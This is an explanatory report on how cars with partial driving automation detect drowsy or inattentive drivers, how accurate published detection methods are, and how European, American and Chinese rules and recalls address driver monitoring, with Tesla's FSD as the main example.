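The 28% isn't an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a motorway. People on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm, and a rubbish bag is a less obvious reason to brake than a van. With only 76 drivers, the true share for this test could also be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. But an attentive driver on a real road must also choose between braking at once and waiting to see whether the car will brake. At 120 km/h, a driver who spots an obstacle seven seconds ahead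 and waits five seconds for the car to respond can no longer stop in time.

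## How does a car detect a drowsy driver, and do its responses work?

A sleeping driver may need much more time to take over than the car can give them, so carmakers try to detect sleepiness before anything goes wrong. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and awake. Sleepiness is hard to detect, and detecting it only helps if the car's response wakes the driver properly, gets them to rest or keeps the car safe without them.

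### From eyelids to a warning

Software in a camera-based system finds the driver's eyes in each image, checks whether the eyelids are open, and analyses the blink pattern to decide whether to warn the driver (*Driver Drowsiness Multi-Method Detection for Vehicles with Autonomous Driving Functions*, 2024). The eye aspect ratio, a common measure of how open an eye is, uses six points that the software marks around the eye. It is (h₁ + h₂) / 2w, where h₁ and h₂ are two measurements of the eye's height and w is its width. An eye 30 mm wide and 9 mm high has a ratio of 0.30, which falls to 0.17 if the lid droops to 5 mm.

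The software then needs a cut-off below which it counts the eyes as closed. Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used 0.21 in *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*. Someone whose open eyes are 30 mm wide and 6 mm high has a height-to-width ratio of 0.20, so the software would always count their eyes as closed.

The software can't tell sleep from a blink in a single image, so it combines many images over a time window. PERCLOS, the share of time the eyes are mostly closed, is often measured over one minute, and a three-second microsleep raises that measurement by only five percentage points. A system therefore needs a short window to catch microsleeps and a longer one to catch sleepiness that builds gradually.

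When the estimate passes a threshold, the car may show a message, sound a chime, repeat the warning more insistently, make the automation unavailable or bring itself to a stop. *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks* (Morris, 2023) reports that Tesla introduced a drowsiness warning in October 2023 that uses yawns, blinks and driving behaviour. In the European Model S manual, Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning* explains that the warning works above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving and only when Self-Driving is off. The car sounds an alert and displays "Take a break". Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on for the next drive. Drivers supervising FSD don't get this warning and depend on Tesla's separate attention checks.

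### What the sensors miss

| What the system measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Force or touch on the steering wheel | A driver who is holding the wheel but is asleep or daydreaming |
| Steering corrections and position in the lane | Sleepiness while the automation is steering |
| Direction of the head | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Direction of gaze | A driver who looks at the road without taking it in |
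| Eyelid opening and blinks | A sleepy driver whose eyes are still open |
| Heart rate, breathing and skin conductance | Whether the driver is watching the road |

The check in the first row is the oldest in Level 2 cars and one of the weakest. The NTSB has long considered it inadequate, according to Marquette University Law School's *A Glimpse into Tesla’s New “Full Self Driving” Technology* (2022). Teslas still use it as a fallback when the camera can't make out the driver's eyes, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla driver filmed asleep at 100 km/h on Canadian highway* (2026), although it can't distinguish an attentive driver from an arm resting on the wheel.

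For years, carmakers have also used steering and lane position to detect drowsiness. Kundinger, Sofra and Riener (2020), in *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection*, point out that road shape and driving experience affect these measures, which also become harder to use once the car is steering. Partial automation therefore makes sleepiness harder to detect this way while making the driver's task duller.

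Cameras still work when the car is steering. They can follow the head, gaze, eyelids and facial expression, but they must work in changing light and on different faces, according to the review *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2026). Sunglasses, an unusual sitting position or something in front of the face can also hide signs of drowsiness. Another review, *Technologies for detecting and monitoring drivers' states* (2024), notes that a system can miss a small yawn that falls between two images.

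More precise gaze tracking might have caught the Philadelphia driver looking at her phone, but it couldn't have helped the test-track drivers who crashed, because they were already looking at the object they hit.

According to Kundinger and colleagues, body signals can change earlier than driving or facial expression, which would allow an earlier warning. But these signals are hard to measure in a car. Few drivers would wear chest electrodes, steering wheel sensors work only while the driver's hands are on the wheel, and clothing can interfere with a camera that tracks breathing. A smartwatch is easier to wear, but road vibration may disturb its readings.

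Some drivers deliberately deceive the monitoring, as Electrek reports, so even a working sensor can give the wrong answer.

### How accurately can software recognise sleepiness?

Published accuracy figures for drowsiness detection range from little better than guessing to 99%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers tested the software, especially whether it had already been given data from the drivers it was tested on.

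In *Classification of driver fatigue in conditionally automated driving* (2024), Meteier, Favre and colleagues recorded the heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance of 63 young drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. Each made two drives of up to 30 minutes, one rural and one urban. About half had been told to sleep less than six hours the night before. The software distinguished these drivers from the rested ones with 99% accuracy, and sleepy periods from alert ones with 73%.

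The 99% accuracy may not hold for new drivers. When the software used one set of measurements for each whole drive, it was right only 71% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% after the researchers cut each drive into 30 pieces of about a minute, which they think gave the software more detail about how the driver's state changed. But they split the pieces randomly between training and testing, and don't report keeping each driver's pieces together. If the software was trained on some of a driver's minutes, it could have recognised that person's usual skin conductance in testing and given the answer it had learned for them, which it couldn't do with a new driver.

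The software that scored 73% may partly have been detecting how long people had been sitting there, rather than how sleepy they were. It had to tell the first five minutes of the country drive from the last five, so guessing would have scored 50%. Meteier and colleagues labelled all the late minutes as sleepy, whatever the driver had reported. On a version of the KSS that goes up to 10, drivers rated themselves 5.05 on average before the country drive and 5.95 at the end, so many were probably not very sleepy. Skin conductance also tended to be higher in the second drive, whichever road came first.

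Kundinger and colleagues found that their software detected drowsiness from heart recordings more accurately in drivers whose data it had been trained on. Thirty people supervised a simulated Level 2 car for 45 minutes, and 27 provided usable heart recordings from a wristband and a medical monitor. Trained raters judged their drowsiness from video. When the training and test data came from the same drivers, the best programs were right 92% of the time using the wristband and 97% using the medical monitor. On new drivers, the best results fell to 73% and 79%.

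Even those lower figures make the software look better than it is. About four-fifths of the recordings were of people who weren't drowsy, so a program that always answered "not drowsy", and therefore never warned anyone, would have scored roughly 79% on the wristband data and 81% on the medical data.

The higher scores are probably due partly to near-duplicate samples, as well as to familiar drivers. Each sample covered five minutes and began two seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring samples shared more than 99% of their data. Random division split many of these near-duplicates between the training and test sets.

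Recent studies that test only on drivers the software was not trained on report modest results. Ajayi and colleagues tried to detect drowsiness from the eyelids of four drivers, each time training on three and testing on the fourth. Their most accurate method was right about 58% of the time. Another method, which they preferred for finding drowsy periods, caught 94% of them in one driver but only 56% in another. Its accuracy averaged 55.6%, compared with 53.0% for always answering "drowsy". An earlier study of the same video collection reported 96%, but did not strictly separate the drivers used for training from those used for testing. Four people are too few to judge camera systems in general, and the software considered at most 30 images at a time, or a second or two of ordinary video.

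Heart signals did slightly better in *Generalizing ECG-based fatigue detection across fatigue-induction paradigms using deep learning* (Kralikova, Spanik and Babusiak, 2026). The researchers trained two programs on heart recordings of 14 people who had been awake for up to 30 hours. The programs were right 60% and 68% of the time on people left out of the training, whereas some earlier studies of the same recordings had claimed more than 98%. The researchers then tested both programs on 20 other people who had spent an hour in a monotonous driving game. The better program classified 13 of the 20 correctly. Its published scores imply that 12 of those 13 were sleepy and only one was alert, so either it would have given many false warnings or its accuracy depended on nearly everyone being sleepy.

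| Study | Signal | Drivers in both training and test | Unseen drivers | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundinger and colleagues | Heart, from a wristband | 92% | 73% | About 79% |
| Kundinger and colleagues | Heart, from a medical monitor | 97% | 79% | About 81% |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Eyelids | Not tested | 58% | About 53% |
| Kralikova and colleagues | Heart | Not tested | 60% and 68% | Not given |

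*Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) compared several collections of recordings and found that drowsy people's body signals differed depending on what had made them drowsy. Detection software trained on people who had missed a night's sleep may therefore do badly with a rested commuter who is bored.

Researchers often make the task easier by leaving out borderline cases. *Fusion of Optimized Indicators from Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2014) describes the usual practice of discarding periods that drivers rate 7 on the KSS. Kralikova and colleagues left out training recordings rated 4 to 6. A warning would be most useful during these middle stages, which drivers pass through before they fall asleep. Detection is also harder when a program must distinguish more levels of drowsiness. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle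 Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* (2025) reports that one program, tested on 30 people in a simulator, was 91% accurate with three levels but only 67% accurate with five.

Researchers test the software against human ratings of drowsiness, which are themselves uncertain. Kundinger's two raters agreed on 191 of 244 one-minute videos (78%) before discussing the rest. The researchers then searched the full recordings and found 201 eye closures of at least a second, in 14 of the 30 people. As a result, they raised 20 of the ratings, mostly because the raters had watched only one minute in five.

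Steering and lane position may give better results while a person is driving. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe, 2025) compared several methods on public data because some earlier studies seemed to have let test data leak into the training. The best method reached 88%, which is encouraging for ordinary driving but of little use when the automation is steering.

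None of these figures is the accuracy of a system on sale. A carmaker can train its software on many more people, and Kundinger and colleagues suggest that a car could adapt to its regular driver over time, though a hired or shared car would have less chance to. Still, the gap between known and unseen drivers is a good reason to distrust any accuracy claim made without stating whose data the test used.

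### Why most warnings can be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if drowsiness is rare. Suppose drivers are drowsy for 100 of 10,000 minutes, and a detector catches 90% of drowsy minutes (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of alert ones (its specificity). It gives 90 correct alarms, but also 495 false ones, which is 5% of the 9,900 alert minutes. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct, and drivers get about three false alarms an hour.

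A designer can make the car require stronger evidence of drowsiness before it responds. The middle column below shows what might happen if this raised specificity to 99.5% but cut sensitivity to 60%. The last column shows the original detector's results if drivers were drowsy 20% of the time, as they might be late at night.

| In 10,000 minutes of driving | Original detector | Stricter detector | Original detector, late at night |
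|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy minutes | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Drowsy minutes missed | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| False alarms | 495 | About 50 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 55% | 82% |

The stricter detector is much less annoying but misses four times as many drowsy minutes. Using the time of day and the length of the drive would help, since the same warning sign is stronger evidence of drowsiness at 3 a.m. than at noon.

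The car could also wait for two drowsy minutes in a row before sounding the alarm. This would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.25% if errors were independent, but errors usually aren't. A driver with naturally narrow eyes, for example, may register as drowsy every minute. Waiting also delays the warning, and a car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres in each extra minute.

The probability of drowsiness that justifies a response depends on the response's benefit and harm. If *p* is the probability that the driver is drowsy, *b* the benefit of responding to a drowsy driver and *c* the harm of responding to an alert one, a response is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a chime does 20 times as much good when the driver is drowsy as harm when the driver is alert, it is worth sounding once *p* exceeds about 5%. Stopping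 in a live motorway lane could cause a crash, and if its benefit and harm were equal, the car should be more than 50% sure that the driver is drowsy before stopping.

This pushes designers towards mild warnings early and strong measures late. A message suggesting a break does little harm when it is wrong, but drivers can easily ignore it, and each false alarm makes the next message less convincing. Designers also face pressure from complaints. Some Tesla owners objected to too many alerts, and Tesla scaled back its eye tracking in May 2025, according to InsideEVs. More recently, Elon Musk said that version 14.3.3 of FSD would "nag" drivers less, SlashGear reports. Owners can't easily tell whether fewer alerts mean better detection or less of it.

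### Do the responses restore alertness?

An alert may get a driver to look up without making them any less sleepy. In *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving* (Weast, 2025), a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compares lane-departure warnings to a rumble strip inside the car, because a sound or a vibrating wheel can jolt a driver awake. This could prevent a crash in the next few seconds, but the driver still needs sleep and may soon nod off again.

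Alerts may help a bored driver more than a sleepy one, as the telephone message helped Mackworth's volunteers, but two warnings didn't keep the San Antonio driver's eyes on the road. Louder or more frequent alerts are more likely to get a reaction, but a driver woken from sleep still has to overcome sleep inertia.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel has a similar weakness. It didn't prevent sleepiness in NASA's simulator or the crashes on the test track. The requirement may shorten the physical part of a takeover, but these results give little reason to think it keeps drivers alert.

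Shared steering gives the driver a more meaningful task. The car makes part of a steering correction and leaves the driver to complete it, so a missing response is a sign that something is wrong. In a simulator, Saito and colleagues tested a safety system that uses this approach to identify drowsy drivers, prevent them from leaving the lane and bring the car to a controlled stop, which protects an unresponsive driver even if they don't wake up.

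An engaging second task can delay sleepiness, as the quiz did in BMW's simulator, but it does not make an already sleepy driver alert. Weast says that loud music and open windows have little effect, but a short nap can help.

Rest is the only one of these responses that deals with the cause, although a driver who is short of sleep needs a nap, not just a break. Weast also reports that roads with plenty of rest areas have fewer crashes than roads without them. This fits the idea that breaks help, but such roads may be safer for other reasons too.

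A car could time breaks according to the driver's condition. *Analysis of Physiological Parameters and Driver Posture for Prevention of Road Accidents* (2025) describes work by Ahlström and colleagues on an algorithm that adapts driving and rest periods during automated driving. The algorithm used heart signals to distinguish people driving from people relaxing in a parked car, and it worked better for drivers whose data it already had. Relaxing isn't the same as sleeping, so a car that counted it as full rest could let a tired person drive for too long.

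Some carmakers also withdraw the automation from drivers who ignore warnings. Tesla does this with a "strike" system, which InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* mentions. Losing the feature may deter a driver from watching films or napping on purpose. But a driver who loses it while struggling to stay awake has to steer, and may be too tired to do so safely. It would be safer to stop the car first and block the feature for the next trip. SlashGear complains that when a driver is dozing off, Tesla's system alerts them instead of pulling the car over.

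Drivers also have to accept the monitoring. In an IIHS study that Weast cites, nine out of ten people whose Subarus had a camera-based system said they used it most or all of the time. This suggests that drivers can tolerate such a system, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system prevents.

### Should a car suggest automation to a sleepy driver?

In September 2025 a hacker who follows Tesla's software found two new messages in version 2025.32.3. One read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" and the other "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused", according to CleanTechnica and MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025). The messages reportedly appear during manual driving and suggest handing the steering to a system that needs an alert supervisor. Tesla's European manual, by contrast, tells a drowsy driver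 to take a break.

Researchers objected at once. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS said that removing more of a drowsy driver's physical engagement "seems extremely counterproductive", and Charlie Klauer of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute warned that giving a tired person less to do could backfire. Both spoke to WIRED, and Landymore repeats their comments in *Tesla Tells Sleepy Drivers to Switch to Its Self-Driving Mode*. The Swedish motorway experiment gives their concern some support, though automation made drivers only slightly sleepier at night. The greater danger may be that a driver who nods off stays asleep for longer when the car is steering.

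The case for the prompts starts with the harm sleepy people do when they drive themselves. Police reports attribute only 1% to 2% of American crashes to drowsiness, but Weast cites a study using cameras in people's cars that put the figure at about 9% to 10%. CleanTechnica's *328,000 Estimated US Accidents A Year From Sleepy Drivers* argues that FSD could save many lives by driving for sleepy people. This is an opinion piece, not a study, but its argument has some force because many tired drivers will carry on whatever the car tells them, and if they fall asleep, a car that stays in its lane may be safer than one with nobody steering.

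Whether a sleepy driver is safer with FSD on than steering depends on how often the car makes dangerous errors, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a sleepy person who is steering dozes off twice an hour, and one episode in 500 ends in a crash, so there is one crash every 250 hours. With FSD on, suppose the same person sleeps for 20 minutes of every hour and catches all the car's errors when awake. If the car makes a dangerous error every 100 hours, a third of these errors happen while the driver is asleep, so there is one crash every 300 hours and FSD is slightly safer. If the car makes such an error every 50 hours, there is one crash every 150 hours and FSD is considerably more dangerous.

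Nobody outside Tesla can estimate these numbers with confidence. The comparison also leaves out drivers who would have stopped if the car hadn't offered to help. The prompt leads them to keep driving instead of resting, with less to do at the wheel. Even if FSD made each hour of drowsy driving somewhat safer, it could cause more crashes by encouraging people to drive drowsy for longer.

The two messages also deserve different judgments. In *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), the congressman distinguishes an alert driver who drifts for a moment from one whom the car has already found to be drowsy. Help with steering is reasonable for the alert driver, who can still supervise, but the drowsy driver has just shown signs of being unable to do so. A lane-keeping system that steps in only when the car drifts would protect the drowsy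 driver from some crashes while still leaving them to steer. If a driver is too sleepy even to steer, the automation could still be useful for the few minutes it takes to reach the next rest area, provided the car tells the driver to stop there.

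## What must manufacturers do to keep drivers attentive?

In Europe, a partially automated system needs official approval before it goes on sale, and the rules limit how long a driver may look away before the car must react. In the United States, no authority approves such a system in advance, but regulators intervene later if they suspect a defect.

### When a driver looks away or lets go

The main European rule for Level 2 systems is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). UNECE is a United Nations body that writes vehicle standards for Europe and many other countries. Under the original text, which took effect in September 2024, a car must monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. A driver who looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h must get these responses:

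| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop |

The deadlines are longer when a driver lets go of the wheel. The car has five seconds to ask the driver to hold it again, or ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver still does not take the wheel, the car must begin to stop within 20 seconds of that request.

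These limits deal with long lapses better than with badly timed glances. In the earlier example of the stopped van, a warning after five seconds would come too late for a driver who looked away just as the van appeared. Carmakers may warn sooner, and the car must also have automatic emergency braking.

Another difficulty is that a driver can count as attentive again after looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, if that is long enough for the situation. The driver in the San Antonio crash looked up for about that long between glances at his screen. The regulation doesn't apply in Texas, but it does cover this behaviour. Carmakers must have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away, although UNECE leaves the details to them.

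If a driver's inattention triggers an emergency stop more than once, the maker must block the system until the car is restarted. A driver could therefore ignore every warning on two occasions, restart the car and switch the automation back on.

The original text covers sleep in much less detail. If a driver has done nothing for a "prolonged" period, which UNECE doesn't define, the car must have a way to check whether they are disengaged. Checking for drowsiness is only one example of how. The text sets no level of sleepiness at which the car must respond and no minimum accuracy. When the car can't detect the driver's eyes, it may judge attention by head position instead. A driver asleep behind sunglasses, with their head upright and a hand resting on the wheel, might pass both main checks.

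### The EU's drowsiness warning

A separate EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), does cover sleepiness. Since July 2022, it has required cars capable of more than 70 km/h to have a drowsiness warning. The car must warn a driver who reaches level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may do so at level 7. Drivers can turn the warnings off, but they normally come back on the next time the car is started.

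To get a system approved, a carmaker must test it on at least ten people. In a simulator, the system must detect more than 40% of the times they become drowsy, averaged across participants. On an open road, 35% is enough. Alternatively, the system can pass a statistical test meant to show that it catches more than 20% of cases for nearly all drivers. The Commission says it set an attainable standard because the technology was relatively immature.

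Carmakers must try to minimise errors, but there is no numerical limit on false alarms. A device that sounded every five minutes, whatever the driver's condition, would score 100% on the required measure. CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, told a working group that it saw no need to add a measure of false alarms and wanted to keep the current drowsiness thresholds, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. But drivers learn to ignore a system that is mostly wrong, so a limit on false alarms would make the test more useful.

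The test also measures only how well the system detects sleepiness. The Commission recommends silencing the warning during the test so that it doesn't change how sleepy participants are before they next rate themselves. This makes the detection result more reliable, but carmakers never have to show that the warning wakes drivers or persuades them to stop.

The biggest weakness of drowsiness warning systems for a supervising driver is that they must detect drowsiness from how the car is being driven, which gives little information about the driver once the car is steering itself. Many rely mainly on the driver's steering, according to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a report by the British transport research organisation TRL. The European Commission lets carmakers choose situations in which the system switches itself off, which may explain why Tesla's European manual limits its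 drowsiness warning to manual driving.

### The EU's distraction warning

The distraction warning, required from July 2024 under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), concerns only where the driver is looking. Under the European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must warn a driver who looks down, for example at their lap or a low screen, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions.

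Even 3.5 seconds is a long time to look away from the road. A study posted on the European Commission's website cites research that found a significantly higher crash risk when drivers look away for more than two seconds. The study also found recommended limits of 1.6 and 2 seconds.

Carmakers may turn this warning off while a Level 2 system is running, if that system has suitable driver monitoring. At motorway speed, a person who is steering must therefore get a warning after looking down for 3.5 seconds, while a person supervising the automation may not get one until five seconds have passed. The Level 2 rule is stricter in other ways, since it covers glances in any direction irrelevant to driving and its final step is to stop the car. But people tend to look away more when the car is steering, so there is little reason to give them longer before the first warning.

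| Rule | Hands | Gaze | Sleepiness | Strongest required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, original text | Yes | Yes | Only as an example | Stop the car |
| EU drowsiness warning | No | No | Yes, but may be off during automation | Warn |
| EU distraction warning | No | Downward only | No | Warn |

UNECE's member countries adopted international versions of both warning rules in 2026, each by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) and *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). More countries may therefore adopt the same limits.

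### Hands-off driving in Europe

UNECE has since allowed Level 2 systems to do more. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an earlier set of amendments introduced rules for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself and for skipping requests to hold the wheel. Member countries adopted a further set in June 2026, according to its *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026). The new rules allow a car to overtake without asking the driver, whose hands can be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it elsewhere, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group.

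ETSC objects that the main safeguard checks whether drivers are looking ahead, which can't show whether they are thinking about the road. UNECE concedes in the original regulation that current monitoring can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement". The test-track crashes also support the objection, because those drivers hit objects they were looking at.

Some governments also had doubts. At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier rules were safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments was meant to add new uses, not to fix safety problems. This didn't answer the question, and the meeting's chair said that safety data from any country would be welcome. Norway liked the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that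 hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres would bring Level 2 too close to full automation.

### The Dutch approval of FSD

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) under UN Regulation 171. Popa reports that the approval took 18 months and was based on 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and more than 400 requirements. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before using the system.

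A distance of 1.6 million kilometres is too short to show how often FSD would cause a fatal crash. Even if there were none over that distance, the true rate could be as high as one every 530,000 kilometres, at 95% confidence. Ordinary European drivers have fatal crashes hundreds of times less often than that. RDW must therefore have relied heavily on other evidence, such as tests of particular situations and Tesla's account of its design.

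Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia accepted the Dutch certificate under EU mutual recognition rules, without testing the system themselves. This brought the total to six countries, including the Netherlands, by mid-September, and the total was twelve or more in a later count. Digital Trends (2026) describes the Dutch approval as provisional. Germany backed EU-wide approval in October, and a vote is expected in December at the earliest.

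The public can't see the assessment behind the approval because Tesla asked in 2024 for it to be confidential. There is a case for some secrecy, since a full description of the monitoring would interest competitors and could help owners who already try to fool the camera with doll heads and photographs of themselves. EU law also provides for some secrecy. For example, carmakers explain confidentially how they stop people tampering with the light that shows a drowsiness system has failed.

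But UN Regulation 171 lets the approving authority decide a lot, including whether a carmaker's measures against misuse are effective. Without the assessment, independent researchers can't tell what RDW accepted as proof, and people in the other countries depend on a decision they can't examine. RDW could keep the software's workings confidential and still publish how often the system failed to detect closed eyes or a covered camera.

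Europe also has less information than the United States about what happens after these systems are approved. ETSC points out that the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving them, whereas American carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA. ETSC wants an EU road safety agency to do this work.

### American recalls and investigations

NHTSA relies mainly on investigating cars already on the road and seeking a recall when it finds a defect. In August 2021 it opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. The investigation began with 11 crashes and covered about 765,000 cars.

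NHTSA's engineers concluded that Autopilot did a lot of the driving but didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged, according to the office of Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled the cars voluntarily. A software update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified how drivers turned automatic steering on and off, added checks, and let the car suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

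By April 2024 NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after it found crashes in cars that had the update and tested updated cars itself. Digital Trends notes that a high completion rate for a software recall shows that cars received the update, not that it worked.

NHTSA is also investigating FSD itself:

| Investigation | Opened | Cars | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
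| Poor visibility | October 2024, upgraded March 2026 | About 3.2 million | Does FSD notice when glare or dust blocks its view, and warn the driver in time? |
| Traffic violations | October 2025 | About 2.9 million | Does FSD obey signals, signs and lane markings, and show the driver what it is about to do? |

Both investigations focus on whether an attentive driver gets enough information to supervise the car, more than on whether Tesla keeps drivers awake. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA cites nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is concerned that even updated versions may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers adequately.

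In the traffic investigation, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 mandatory crash reports from carmakers. They describe cars running red lights, entering the wrong side of the road and going straight from lanes marked for turning. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including whether the system had classified the driver as attentive. It also asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

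This request could fill some gaps in the evidence on real-world driving, because NHTSA also asked for the miles travelled each month with FSD on and off. But the request covers only one company, and NHTSA didn't ask how often drivers fall asleep without crashing.

In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to the transportation secretary about the 43 videos that NBC News had found. He asked whether NHTSA had discussed sleeping drivers with Tesla, how many crashes since January 2024 had involved drowsy or inattentive drivers using Autopilot or FSD, and whether the agency had tested the cabin camera with sunglasses, hats or a covered lens. He also asked what findings would make NHTSA treat weak driver monitoring as a defect that required a recall. With a clear answer to that question, carmakers would know in advance what standard they have to meet.

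Krishnamoorthi asked for a written reply by 30 September. When CNA published its report on the letter, Tesla, NHTSA and the transportation department had not responded to requests for comment.

### China's new standard and the safety ratings

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Digital Trends reports that the standard covers how cars respond to hazards and interact with the driver, requires carmakers to set up processes for ensuring safety, and calls for tests by outside organisations. The standard doesn't apply to Level 2 systems such as FSD. China's representative told the January meeting that the country was developing a separate national standard corresponding to UN Regulation 171.

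Safety ratings have no legal force, but they can put pressure on carmakers. IIHS rates partial automation on whether the car monitors both the driver's eyes and hands, escalates its alerts quickly, slows down if the driver doesn't respond and then keeps the automation off for the rest of the drive. Its first ratings, in March 2024, judged 11 of 14 systems poor, including Autopilot, FSD and BlueCruise. Two were marginal, one from Lexus was acceptable and none was good. Carmakers have changed their software since, so these results don't reliably describe cars on sale now.

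Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their star ratings, pays more attention to sleep. Its draft criteria in *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024) define sleep as unconsciousness from fatigue lasting more than a few seconds, and treat an unresponsive driver as a separate case. They also describe a mode in which the car's safety systems warn or intervene earlier to compensate for an impaired driver. This is a sensible use of an uncertain detector, because mistaking an alert driver for an impaired one only makes the car more cautious.

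### Prevent misuse or warn against it?

Carmakers can foresee that some owners will sleep, text or watch films while the car drives, but people disagree about whether telling them not to is enough. Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible, and there are reasonable arguments for requiring no more of the carmaker. Drivers are adults who have read the instructions or could have. Monitoring strict enough to catch everyone who misuses the system would also bother many people who don't, and some of them would turn the automation off and drive tired without it. Determined owners will find ways around a monitoring camera anyway.

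UNECE goes further, requiring carmakers to "take effective measures to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a warning in the manual isn't enough if it doesn't work. But the regulation doesn't define "effective", and its introduction only requires systems to "aim to prevent" the risks of misuse. In the 2023 recall, NHTSA similarly treated weak safeguards against misuse as a problem with the car as well as with its drivers.

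Instructions do little to prevent accidental sleep. They can also fail with drivers who are awake, like those who crashed on the test track despite being told about the system's limits. The Dutch quiz may correct some false beliefs about FSD, but there is no reason to expect it to keep anyone alert on a long drive. A crash can also hurt people who never agreed to the risk, such as those in the other car or police officers at the roadside.

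A carmaker also can't easily call misuse unforeseeable when its own statements describe or encourage it. Tesla acknowledges in its manual that its camera monitoring doesn't work when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state, but when someone asked Elon Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

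No carmaker can prevent all misuse, so a workable duty has to depend on how much of a burden a safeguard imposes and how much harm it prevents. Blocking the automation when the camera is covered barely inconveniences an honest driver. Blocking it for everyone in sunglasses would be a greater burden, although a better camera might make that unnecessary. Stopping the car when a driver doesn't respond is harder to get right, but it is the only one of these measures that protects other people from a driver who stays asleep. Regulators could make the duty easier to enforce by testing whether the car detects that a supervising driver's eyes have closed, how long it takes and what it does next.

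## Does it matter whether the person is called a driver or a passenger?

"Driver", "user" and "passenger" each carry different duties. Someone asleep in the driver's seat may be a driver neglecting the road or a passenger doing nothing wrong, depending on which feature is running and which country's law applies. A carmaker has to keep the person in that seat attentive only if that person has a duty to pay attention. People who misunderstand which term applies to them may sleep when they should be watching.

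### One seat, three roles

In the engineering standard J3016, SAE International defines a passenger as a user with "no role in the operation of that vehicle". Where the person sits makes no difference. In one example, a person drives onto a motorway, switches on a Level 4 feature and switches it off before the exit. That person is a driver, then a passenger, then a driver again, without changing seats. With a Level 3 feature, they would be a fallback-ready user while it was on.

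These roles never overlap. "There are no in-betweens!" one of the people behind the standard told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021).

A person's role depends on how the manufacturer designed the feature, not on what the person does, so falling asleep doesn't turn a driver into a passenger. A driver who ignores the road "still has the role of driver", according to SAE International. Similarly, a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, because the feature still depends on someone to take over.

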